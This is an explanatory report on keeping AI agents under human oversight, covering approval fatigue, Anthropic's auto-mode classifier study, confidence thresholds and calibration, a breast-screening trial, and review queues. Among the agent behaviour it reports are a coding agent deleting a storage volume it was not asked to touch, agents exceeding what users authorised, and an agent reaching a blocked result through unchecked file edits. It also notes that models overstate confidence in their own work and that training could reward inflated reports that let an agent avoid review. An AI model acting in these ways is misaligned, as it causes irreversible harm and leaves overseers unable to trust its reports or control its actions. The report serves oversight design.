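Approval workflows depend on a reviewer who reads the request. *Let the Agent Do It* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. The usual name for the problem is approval fatigue.

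Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment so far on how people answer approval prompts. The company wanted to know whether its auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions for the user, was at least as safe as a typical user answering prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

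| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. The testers therefore seem to have been even weaker than usual on the commands that the classifier missed, which is a reason to doubt that a tired human will make a good backstop.

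The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason the testers blocked so few, because those who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands in six. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

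Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. The study's design therefore deserves a close look, though a gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance. How well the results apply to ordinary users depends on how much the testers resembled them. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, and clicking "approve" was the quickest way to finish a paid task. Nobody has tested it, but a developer looking after a live customer database would probably catch more than 13.6%.

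The sample of dangerous commands is also less convincing than the sample of people, because Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If the testers all saw the same few dozen, the 89% describes the classifier's performance on only those commands. The experiment measured only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests partly address this, since the full classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

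### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many click without reading. By itself, the figure is very weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 1 in 100 deserved a refusal. The evidence for inattention comes from the experiment, and the 97% approval rate is merely consistent with it.

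Many users choose to skip some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* similarly found that in 80 of its 290 reports, the user had told the agent to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. Without an automated check, these users would probably have no check at all.

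Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade how much harm each one contained and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, so the ranking across all sessions could be reversed if the system flagged a larger share of auto-mode sessions. For example, if it flagged 500 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include about 32 harmful manual ones and 48 harmful auto-mode ones. These flagging rates are hypothetical, and the real ones might instead widen auto mode's advantage. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep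 manual approval.

The classifier did worse in Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation, which was more realistic in one way because it used actions from real sessions. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic called 17% "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand. The August study suggests that few people do this, but the advice still applies to them, and Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

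### Independent tests

Yan ran a preregistered experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group that approved or denied every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

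Several differences could explain this. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the amount or recipient, rather than shell commands. They answered 18 prompts, too few to cause much fatigue. Overreach was also common, occurring in 7 of the 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones. A person's blocking rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the person.

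In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. This is close to what many designers recommend. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read them, while one who gets three hundred will approve a malicious action out of habit. Yan's second group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the people who had to decide everything. The session was too short to test the claim about fatigue, but it shows that people can still approve nearly half of the overreaching actions even when a filter refers every one to them.

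Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when an action came up, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. These results call for some caution because Yan recruited part of this group later, and because "overreach" here means only that the task didn't call for the action. In the group that decided everything, for example, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and most of them may simply have been glad of the call.

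Outside tests of auto mode have found weaknesses that Anthropic's experiment couldn't. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, a test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, and examined the 253 actions that followed. Of these, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier because a developer can normally undo them. When the usual command was missing, the agent sometimes made such edits instead and reached the same result without a check. An 89% success rate on the commands a classifier checks doesn't cover these edits. besthub.dev reports a high overall rate of missed dangers, but the researchers used an older model and deliberately chose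 hard cases, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call when the instruction came from the user. This is largely intended, since the classifier is meant to block what the user hasn't authorised. As a result, auto mode offers little protection against the user's own mistakes, whereas an approval prompt at least gives the user a second chance to notice them.

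Anthropic's staff have sometimes sounded more confident than the data justify. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes the company's Cat Wu as saying that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". In one outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with all permission checks off, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used synthetic attacks to look for failures in the classifier itself. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

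### What changes when a model approves

A model that reviews approval requests checks the ten-thousandth as thoroughly as the first, and it responds quickly enough for an agent to work for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but early adopters may already have been the busiest users.

The main loss is that the system infers what the user wants from earlier messages instead of prompting them for an answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, when a one-word reply from the user would have settled the question.

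A second model is safer as a source of flags than of approvals, but auto mode's two stages show how this caution can block ordinary actions too. The fast first stage errs towards blocking. Alone, it missed only 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, but a bank might reasonably prefer fewer misses.

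The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway it. This gives it some of the independence of a second signatory. But it is still a model made by the same company as the agent, and the two may share blind spots in a way that two clerks from different departments don't.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a classifier approves a bad refund than when a human reviewer does. The log names the reviewer, whereas a classifier's decision traces back to whoever wrote its rules. In auto mode, that means Anthropic for the defaults and the user or their employer for any changes. But naming a reviewer provides little accountability if that person clicked "yes" 300 times that day. For routine actions, the evidence favours the classifier over a person answering a stream of prompts, but nobody has compared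 it with a reviewer who has a clear description and enough time to assess rare and irreversible actions.

### Approving the plan

Anthropic's data suggests that people are more useful reviewing plans than individual permission requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The high rejection rate shows that users read the plans, but not that they review them for safety. A plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command, and many rejections are probably about the choice of library or a misunderstood request.

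A plan is in ordinary language and states a purpose, so the user can compare it with what they had in mind. When asked to approve a single command in the middle of a task, they first have to work out what it is for. A plan also arrives before the work begins, when changing direction takes little work. DORA's advice to review code during development, instead of at a board meeting just before release, follows the same logic. Products have started to use this approach, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* names the coding agent Devin as one that asks for approval of a plan instead of each step. There is still little evidence that this prevents harm. *Let the Agent Do It* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points within a task to confirming only at the end, but their preference doesn't show that they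 caught more errors that way.

A plan can't list what the agent will discover along the way. If the user approves "fix the login problem in the test environment" and the agent then finds a damaged database, the approval doesn't cover what to do with it. The system would have to compare each later action with the plan and ask again when one doesn't fit. In the PocketOS case, deleting a storage volume wouldn't have appeared in any sensible plan for fixing a credentials problem, so even a crude comparison might have stopped it. A model would have to judge less obvious departures, with the same risk of reading too much into what the user had agreed to. For an action like the $180 refund, the shop would still want a person to approve the exact amount and card.

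## Confidence thresholds

The shop's approval rule sends every refund above $100 to a person, but the average request is for $40, so most requests are below the limit. The agent will get some of these wrong too, and reviewing them all would take dozens of people. A confidence threshold uses the system's estimate of its chance of being right to select the cases that most need human review.

### A check and an estimate

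When the clerk's program checks that a refund is no larger than the payment, anyone can verify the result from the two figures. A confidence threshold is harder to verify because one of the numbers being compared is an estimate. If a refund scores 0.93 against a threshold of 0.95, nobody can look up whether 0.93 was correct for that customer. At best, the shop can find out whether refunds that scored about 0.93 turned out right about 93% of the time.

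*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on authorisation in multi-agent systems, criticises the field for using "verified" at the commit point to mean both that an action follows the rules and that it is what the user wanted. Code can establish the first, but a system can only estimate the second. The paper recommends that the system tell the user this is an estimate and show its confidence.

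### Where the number comes from

Some systems use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of goods into "damaged" and "undamaged". It gives each category a score, and the scores usually add up to 1. A score of 0.93 for "damaged" can be read as a 93% probability only if someone has checked that about 93% of the photographs with that score do show damaged goods.

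A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the agent has to answer "valid" or "invalid", the probability of the first token can serve as its confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because the probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. For example, the model divides probability between "The lamp arrived broken" and "The lamp was broken on arrival", although they mean the same thing.

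The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and large models on command-line tasks, gives each model the task instruction, asks five times for its probability of success between 0 and 1, and averages the answers. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, like the PocketOS agent's account of why it deleted the database.

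A system can also ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of the ten match, the confidence is 0.9. This takes ten times as much compute as asking once. The method can detect guesses, because they tend to vary, but it misses consistent mistakes, such as when a misleading caption on a photograph leads the model to the same wrong answer all ten times.

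### Setting the cut-off

In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed text should decline to identify a character. Researchers call this the reject option. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose freedom depends on their stated confidence, traces today's "defer to human" option to it.

The argument needs only the costs of an error and a review. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a reviewer who always finds the error looks first, the cost is *r*. The shop should therefore refer a case when

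(1 − *p*) × *L* > *r*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *r*/*L*.

A single confidence threshold for every refund would be wrong for nearly all of them, because the right threshold depends on the size of the refund. A review costs the shop $2 and a wrong $40 refund costs it $40. Since $2 / $40 is 5%, the shop should refer any $40 refund on which the agent's confidence is below 95%. For a $400 refund, the threshold rises to 99.5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this form, in which the relative cost of a referral, and so the threshold, can differ from case to case.

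Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a fraction *k* of them, a review saves *k* × (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − *r*/(*kL*). With reviewers who catch half the errors, the $40 threshold is 90%. The last column below sets *k* to 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, only to illustrate how very inattentive reviewers would change the threshold.

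| Refund | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | Refer below 80% | Refer below 60% | Never refer |
| $40 | Refer below 95% | Refer below 90% | Refer below 63% |
| $400 | Refer below 99.5% | Refer below 99% | Refer below 96% |

The worse its reviewers are, the fewer cases an organization should send them. Raising the confidence threshold, as a manager worried about errors may want to do, mostly adds ineffective reviews. Spending the money on better information or more time for reviewers would do more good.

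Refusing an honest customer may cost the shop far more than $40, though the sums so far assume that every error costs the same. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $100 in lost business, and the agent estimates the chance that each claim is genuine. Paying without review makes sense when that chance is above 95%, as before. Refusing without review makes sense only when it is below 2%, because 2% of $100 is $2. A person reviews everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system using such rules only needs to know which side of a cut-off the probability is on, not its exact value. The agent would pay a $40 refund without review at either 97% or 99%, for example.

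Chow's rule gives the lowest possible cost only if the probabilities are exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice and that the costs are usually unknown too. It instead proposes limiting the share of cases the system may decline to classify.

### How much to automate

A team that can't put a price on errors can still choose from a curve. It sorts past cases by confidence, imagines automating only the most confident ones, and plots the error rate among those against their share of the total. Researchers call this selective classification, and they call the automated share coverage. Here are three points on an invented curve for the shop's 10,000 daily requests, assuming $40 errors and reviewers who catch everything:

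| Handled automatically | Error rate among those | Wrong refunds a day | Cases referred | Cost of errors and reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6% | 600 | 0 | $24,000 |
| 80% | 2% | 160 | 2,000 | $10,400 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 25 | 5,000 | $11,000 |

Referring the least certain fifth of requests for review removes almost three-quarters of the errors. Referring another 3,000 requests isn't quite worth it, because it costs $6,000 and prevents errors worth $5,400. The shop would also have to work out who would do those reviews.

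The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the agent gave 99% where it should have given 90%, and 90% where it should have given 60%, the shop could still refer the bottom fifth and get the same result. Researchers measure how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

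### Learning to defer

Both methods estimate how likely the agent is to be wrong but treat the reviewer's skill as fixed. If a photograph is too blurred for the agent, it may be too blurred for the reviewer as well, and the $2 spent on review is wasted. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right about the case at hand. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Under this approach, the agent should refer a $40 refund when the reviewer's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than its own. If the agent is 70% sure about a blurred photograph and the reviewer would also be right 70% of the time, the agent should keep the case. Even when it is 93% sure about a supposedly counterfeit watch, it should refer the case if the reviewer knows watches well enough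 to be right more than 98% of the time.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this idea on image labelling. The researchers split real human labels into three groups and added errors so that each group was reliable on different kinds of image. Their method learned to send images to the groups that suited them. The result is encouraging, but the experts' strengths were artificial and did not change within a test. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers experts whose performance changes over time, a situation probably closer to that of a reviewer at the end of a shift.

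Learning to defer needs a lot of data about each reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a setting where the system also finds out the right answer only for cases it sends to a person. If the shop's agent is wrong about a type of refund it always handles alone, no reviewer corrects it, so the shop also needs to audit a random sample of automatic decisions.

### Calibration

Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence scores, meaning scores that match how often the system is right. If the agent states 95% confidence for each of 1,000 refunds, about 950 of them should be correct.

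Suppose an agent's stated confidence meets the 95% threshold on 1,000 refunds, but only 880 are correct. The shop pays all 1,000 without review. Each wrong refund loses $40, so the expected loss is $4.80 a case, while a review would have cost $2. The shop loses $4,800 to save $2,000. Even if reviewers had caught only half the errors, review would have been worthwhile, because reviews and missed errors together would have cost $4.40 a case. Nothing in the log would look wrong, because every refund met the threshold.

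To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence, for example into bins of ten percentage points, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. This average can hide a larger gap at the cut-off. If the agent gives half its answers with 95% confidence and gets 88% of them right, and gives the other half with 70% confidence and gets 70% right, the expected calibration error is a respectable 3.5 percentage points, even though the gap at the shop's cut-off is 7 points.

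Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and more confident mistakes raise the score more. A wrong answer at 95% confidence has a squared difference of 0.90, compared with 0.36 at 60%.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence threshold useful. An agent that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to review.

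### How well calibrated are language models?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could to some extent predict which questions they would answer correctly. In results from 2026, such predictions range from about as good as a person's to useless, depending on the task and the model.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked a range of models its questions three times each, and one human tester once. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of the human's 0.105. Its expected calibration error was about 7 percentage points, compared with the human's 5. One tester answering 200 questions can't represent people in general, so the differences between models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error was 17 points. Among the larger Opus models, the error rose from 12 points in version 4.1 to 14 in version 4.5, then fell to 7 in version 4.6, so a team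 can't assume that the next version will be better calibrated than the last.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated overall on questions about mathematical proofs. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points. But at the top confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was under 1 point, while Gemini 3.1's was 12. A threshold uses only that top level, so one model can be safe to automate while another with the same average error is not.

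*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited newer models on questions that they had to research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence on these was 98.5%, but it was right on 82.9%. In a harder condition with buried evidence, it gave 118 such answers and was right on 81.4%. Only five answers fell between 60 and 89, and four of them were wrong. A cut-off at 90 would have sent those five to a person and let through about 22 errors. If the shop's agent behaved like this, the average loss on an automatic $40 refund would be around $7, and raising the threshold would barely help because nearly all the scores are near the top of the scale. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale in the same audit, which leaves more room to choose a useful threshold.

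### Agents judging their own work

An agent's task can go wrong at any of dozens of steps, so its chance of success is harder to estimate than that of a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make this estimate on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Three models wrote solutions. A second copy of each model then inspected the solutions, without running the tests, and estimated the chance that they were correct.

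| Model | Average estimate after inspecting the work | Actual success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were much too high and barely distinguished good work from bad. For all three models, copies that saw only the task and the existing code were slightly better at telling successes from failures than copies that also saw the solution, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the model gave an estimate of 45% before any work and correctly noted the main risk. After it saw a tidy patch, the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

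Asking Claude for a new estimate of its chance of success partway through a task didn't help much either. Its average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a system that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have done so on nearly every task.

The study exaggerates overconfidence because its tasks were so hard. A model that stated 75% confidence every time would look very overconfident on them, but perfectly calibrated on tasks it solved three times in four. Routine refunds are presumably easier than changes to several files of unfamiliar code. The low AUROC figures are more worrying, because a higher success rate wouldn't necessarily improve them.

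Two remedies reduced the calibration error. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, cut the error from 42 points to 30 for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, this only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, brought GPT's error down to 1 point. But rescaling can't change the order of the scores. With an AUROC of 0.58, calibrated estimates would mostly fall near the overall success rate of 35%, and a 95% threshold would correctly send everything to a person.

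*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence exceeded actual success for all three methods it tested. It rates the scores more favorably for ranking, concluding that they can order cases but must be recalibrated before they can serve as probabilities.

Training can make confidence scores more or less reliable. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* treats the confidence report as something an agent can choose separately from its action. If a high score lets the agent proceed without human review, and training rewards finished tasks, training also rewards reporting high scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a fairly small model for confidence that matched the outcome. This produced a usable early warning of failure on household tasks in a text-based simulation, without lowering the success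 rate. The model learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempt at a given task would fail. A shop could use such a signal to send people the types of refund the agent often gets wrong, but couldn't rely on it to catch an occasional bad decision on a type the agent usually gets right. Results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive because the agent succeeded too rarely.

### A threshold in medicine: the MASAI trial

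The strongest evidence that a threshold can divide work between software and people comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

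In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the cut-off was based on earlier studies, in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. If the program produced no score, two radiologists read the images as usual, so the system failed closed.

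*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers detected. The latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
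| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support in the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate matters most, because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, but Gommers and colleagues give a range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction.

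It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the threshold. Transpara marked suspicious areas on the images that scored 8 or more, and radiologists could see the scores. The marks probably account for much of the extra detection, since removing a second reader can hardly increase detection by itself. The radiologists seem to have used their own judgment as well. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

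MASAI's score measured the risk of cancer, whereas a confidence threshold in the strict sense uses the system's chance of being right. The two often lead to the same referrals, but they differ when a program is very sure that an image shows cancer, because that image still needs the most attention. At least one person also still read every image in MASAI, whereas no one at the shop reviews a refund above the threshold.

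The trial provides almost no evidence about language models. It tested one version of a program with a single narrow task, on images from one make of machine, read by mostly experienced radiologists in one region. Pathology reports and a cancer registry eventually showed which decisions were wrong. A refund agent, by contrast, reads whatever customers write, its confidence score may just be text it generated, and the shop may never learn which refunds were mistakes. Language models can still be tested with the trial's method, which was to fix the cut-off in advance, compare it with the existing procedure in a randomised trial, and follow up the cases that the system passed.

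### When the scores shift

A well-chosen threshold can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. Transpara's makers had calibrated its scale so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, 7.2% did, so fewer women than expected got a second reader, although nobody had decided to reduce the number.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shift, observed in real time. The team ran Google's mammography system at two British screening services, without letting it affect patients' care, with cut-offs they had chosen using images from around 2016. In live use, starting in late 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the team raised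 the cut-offs, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well above the team's target of no more than 2 percentage points over the human reader.

The system still told cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, with its AUROC staying at 0.98, but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. New equipment was one likely reason. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues also note that the system's score was not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease, and suggest that a calibration step might make cut-offs easier to transfer between sites.

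They noticed the problem because the system flagged too many women, and recall rates are available within days. A shift toward flagging too few would be harder to catch. If the shop's agent became more confident, it would refer fewer cases to its reviewers, and the shop might not notice any errors until it saw its bank statement. A sudden fall in referrals should therefore trigger the same alarm as a sudden rise.

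Updates can also shift scores, even when they improve the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, and the share of past false alarms that did so rose from 25.2% to 31.4%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, from 45% to 44.5%, but 23 cancers moved into the top score and 24 dropped out of it. A hospital that kept its old cut-off after the update would have a better detector overall but would give some women with cancer less scrutiny than before.

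Even a new prompt can change what a language model's confidence score means. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, found that its prompts, which spell out what each confidence range means, substantially improved calibration in every model it tested. This improvement is easy to make, but a 90 under the old prompt doesn't mean the same thing as a 90 under the new one, so the team has to measure calibration again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

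Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because calibration applies only to cases like those already measured. If the shop starts selling electric bicycles, a classifier trained on photographs of lamps must still divide its probability among the categories it knows, and it may give 0.98 to one of them. New kinds of cases therefore don't reliably get low scores. Kelly and colleagues' system used fixed rules to exclude breast implants, missing views and undersized images before it calculated a score. The shop could likewise send every bicycle refund to a person until it has checked a few hundred.

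### Sure and unauthorised

Confidence measures how likely the system is to be right about a particular question, so the shop has to check which question that is. An agent may be 99% sure that a payment will go through even when it should not make the payment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, points out that high confidence in the success of a harmful action increases the risk. For example, the PocketOS agent deleted the storage volume with a command that was very likely to work.

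An agent can exceed its instructions without an attacker's involvement. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) built a test of agents from 44 real cases in which this happened, excluding those where the agent or the person in charge meant harm. Under ordinary pressure to finish a task, an agent can correctly judge how to finish it but misjudge whether it is authorized to do so.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) puts the checks in a fixed order. The system first denies anything that written policy forbids, whatever the confidence. It then asks a clarifying question if confidence is low, and requires explicit confirmation for high-risk actions even if confidence is high. Only an action with high confidence and low risk runs immediately. Confidence can therefore only narrow what the agent is allowed to do.

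Chow's rule raises the threshold with the stakes, and *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) similarly proposes stricter thresholds for more severe actions. This can replace separate risk tiers only while the shop can check that the agent is as accurate as the threshold requires. At $400, the threshold is 99.5%, and the shop would need about 600 automatic refunds in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that the agent's error rate was below 0.5%. For a $40,000 payment to a supplier, the threshold is 99.995%, and the same check would take about 60,000 payments without an error. Few shops will ever make that many, and the model would change long before they finished. The agent can still report 99.995% confidence before any of this checking is done, so for payments like that, the shop should ask a person, however sure the agent is.

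## Review queues

If the shop's rules refer 10% of its 10,000 daily requests to people, reviewers get 1,000 cases a day. Each case waits in a review queue until a reviewer is free. A confidence threshold is calculated on the assumption that somebody competent will review each referred case properly and in time. Whether that happens depends on how the queue works and how many people staff it.

### Queues that already exist

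Many organisations ran review queues long before they had agents.

| Queue | What enters it | Usual order | When people review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card fraud alerts | Payments that software scores as suspicious | Risk and amount | Before the money moves if the bank holds the payment, otherwise after |
| Content moderation | Posts that users or software report | Severity and reach | Mostly after publication |
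| Radiology worklist | Every scan that needs a report | Medical urgency, then time of arrival | Before treatment |
| Bug triage | Fault reports from users and tests | Severity and number of users affected | After release |

The shop's queue contains only the items that software has flagged, like a fraud analyst's queue of flagged payments. A radiologist, by contrast, eventually sees every scan on the list.

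### The parts of a queue

A case may enter the shop's queue because the refund is above $100, the agent's confidence is too low, or the control component failed to look up an earlier refund. The queue should show the reviewer which rule triggered the review, because a blurred photograph and a missing payment record require different checks.

Reviewing cases in order of arrival is simple and seems fair, but it can put a $10 refund ahead of a $400 one. The shop also has to decide who gets each case. If reviewers choose their own cases, they will probably leave the hard ones, so most queues give the next case to the next free person. Some cases have to go to a specialist, such as someone who can recognise a counterfeit watch.

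Reviewers need to see the exact action and the evidence for it, as they do in an approval workflow. They also need a deadline, and the system needs a rule for cases not reviewed by then. The deadline should depend on when events outside the queue would make a review too late. For example, if pending store credit becomes spendable after a day, a two-day review target is too long.

Finally, the reviewer's decision has to reach the control component, which pays or refuses the refund, and the customer, who needs an answer. Designers can easily forget that the team running the agent needs it too. If the team doesn't see the decisions, twelve reviewers could each refuse three refunds for the same kettle without anyone noticing that the agent has misread the kettle's warranty 36 times.

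### Reviewing before or after the commit point

A bank can hold a suspicious payment until an analyst clears it, which prevents losses but delays honest customers. If it instead lets the payment go and investigates afterwards, it may not get the money back.

If the shop holds refunds for review, the manager also hears about a backlog within days because waiting customers complain. If the shop pays before review, a backlog doesn't inconvenience customers, so the manager may see no reason to hire another reviewer even as the money becomes harder to recover.

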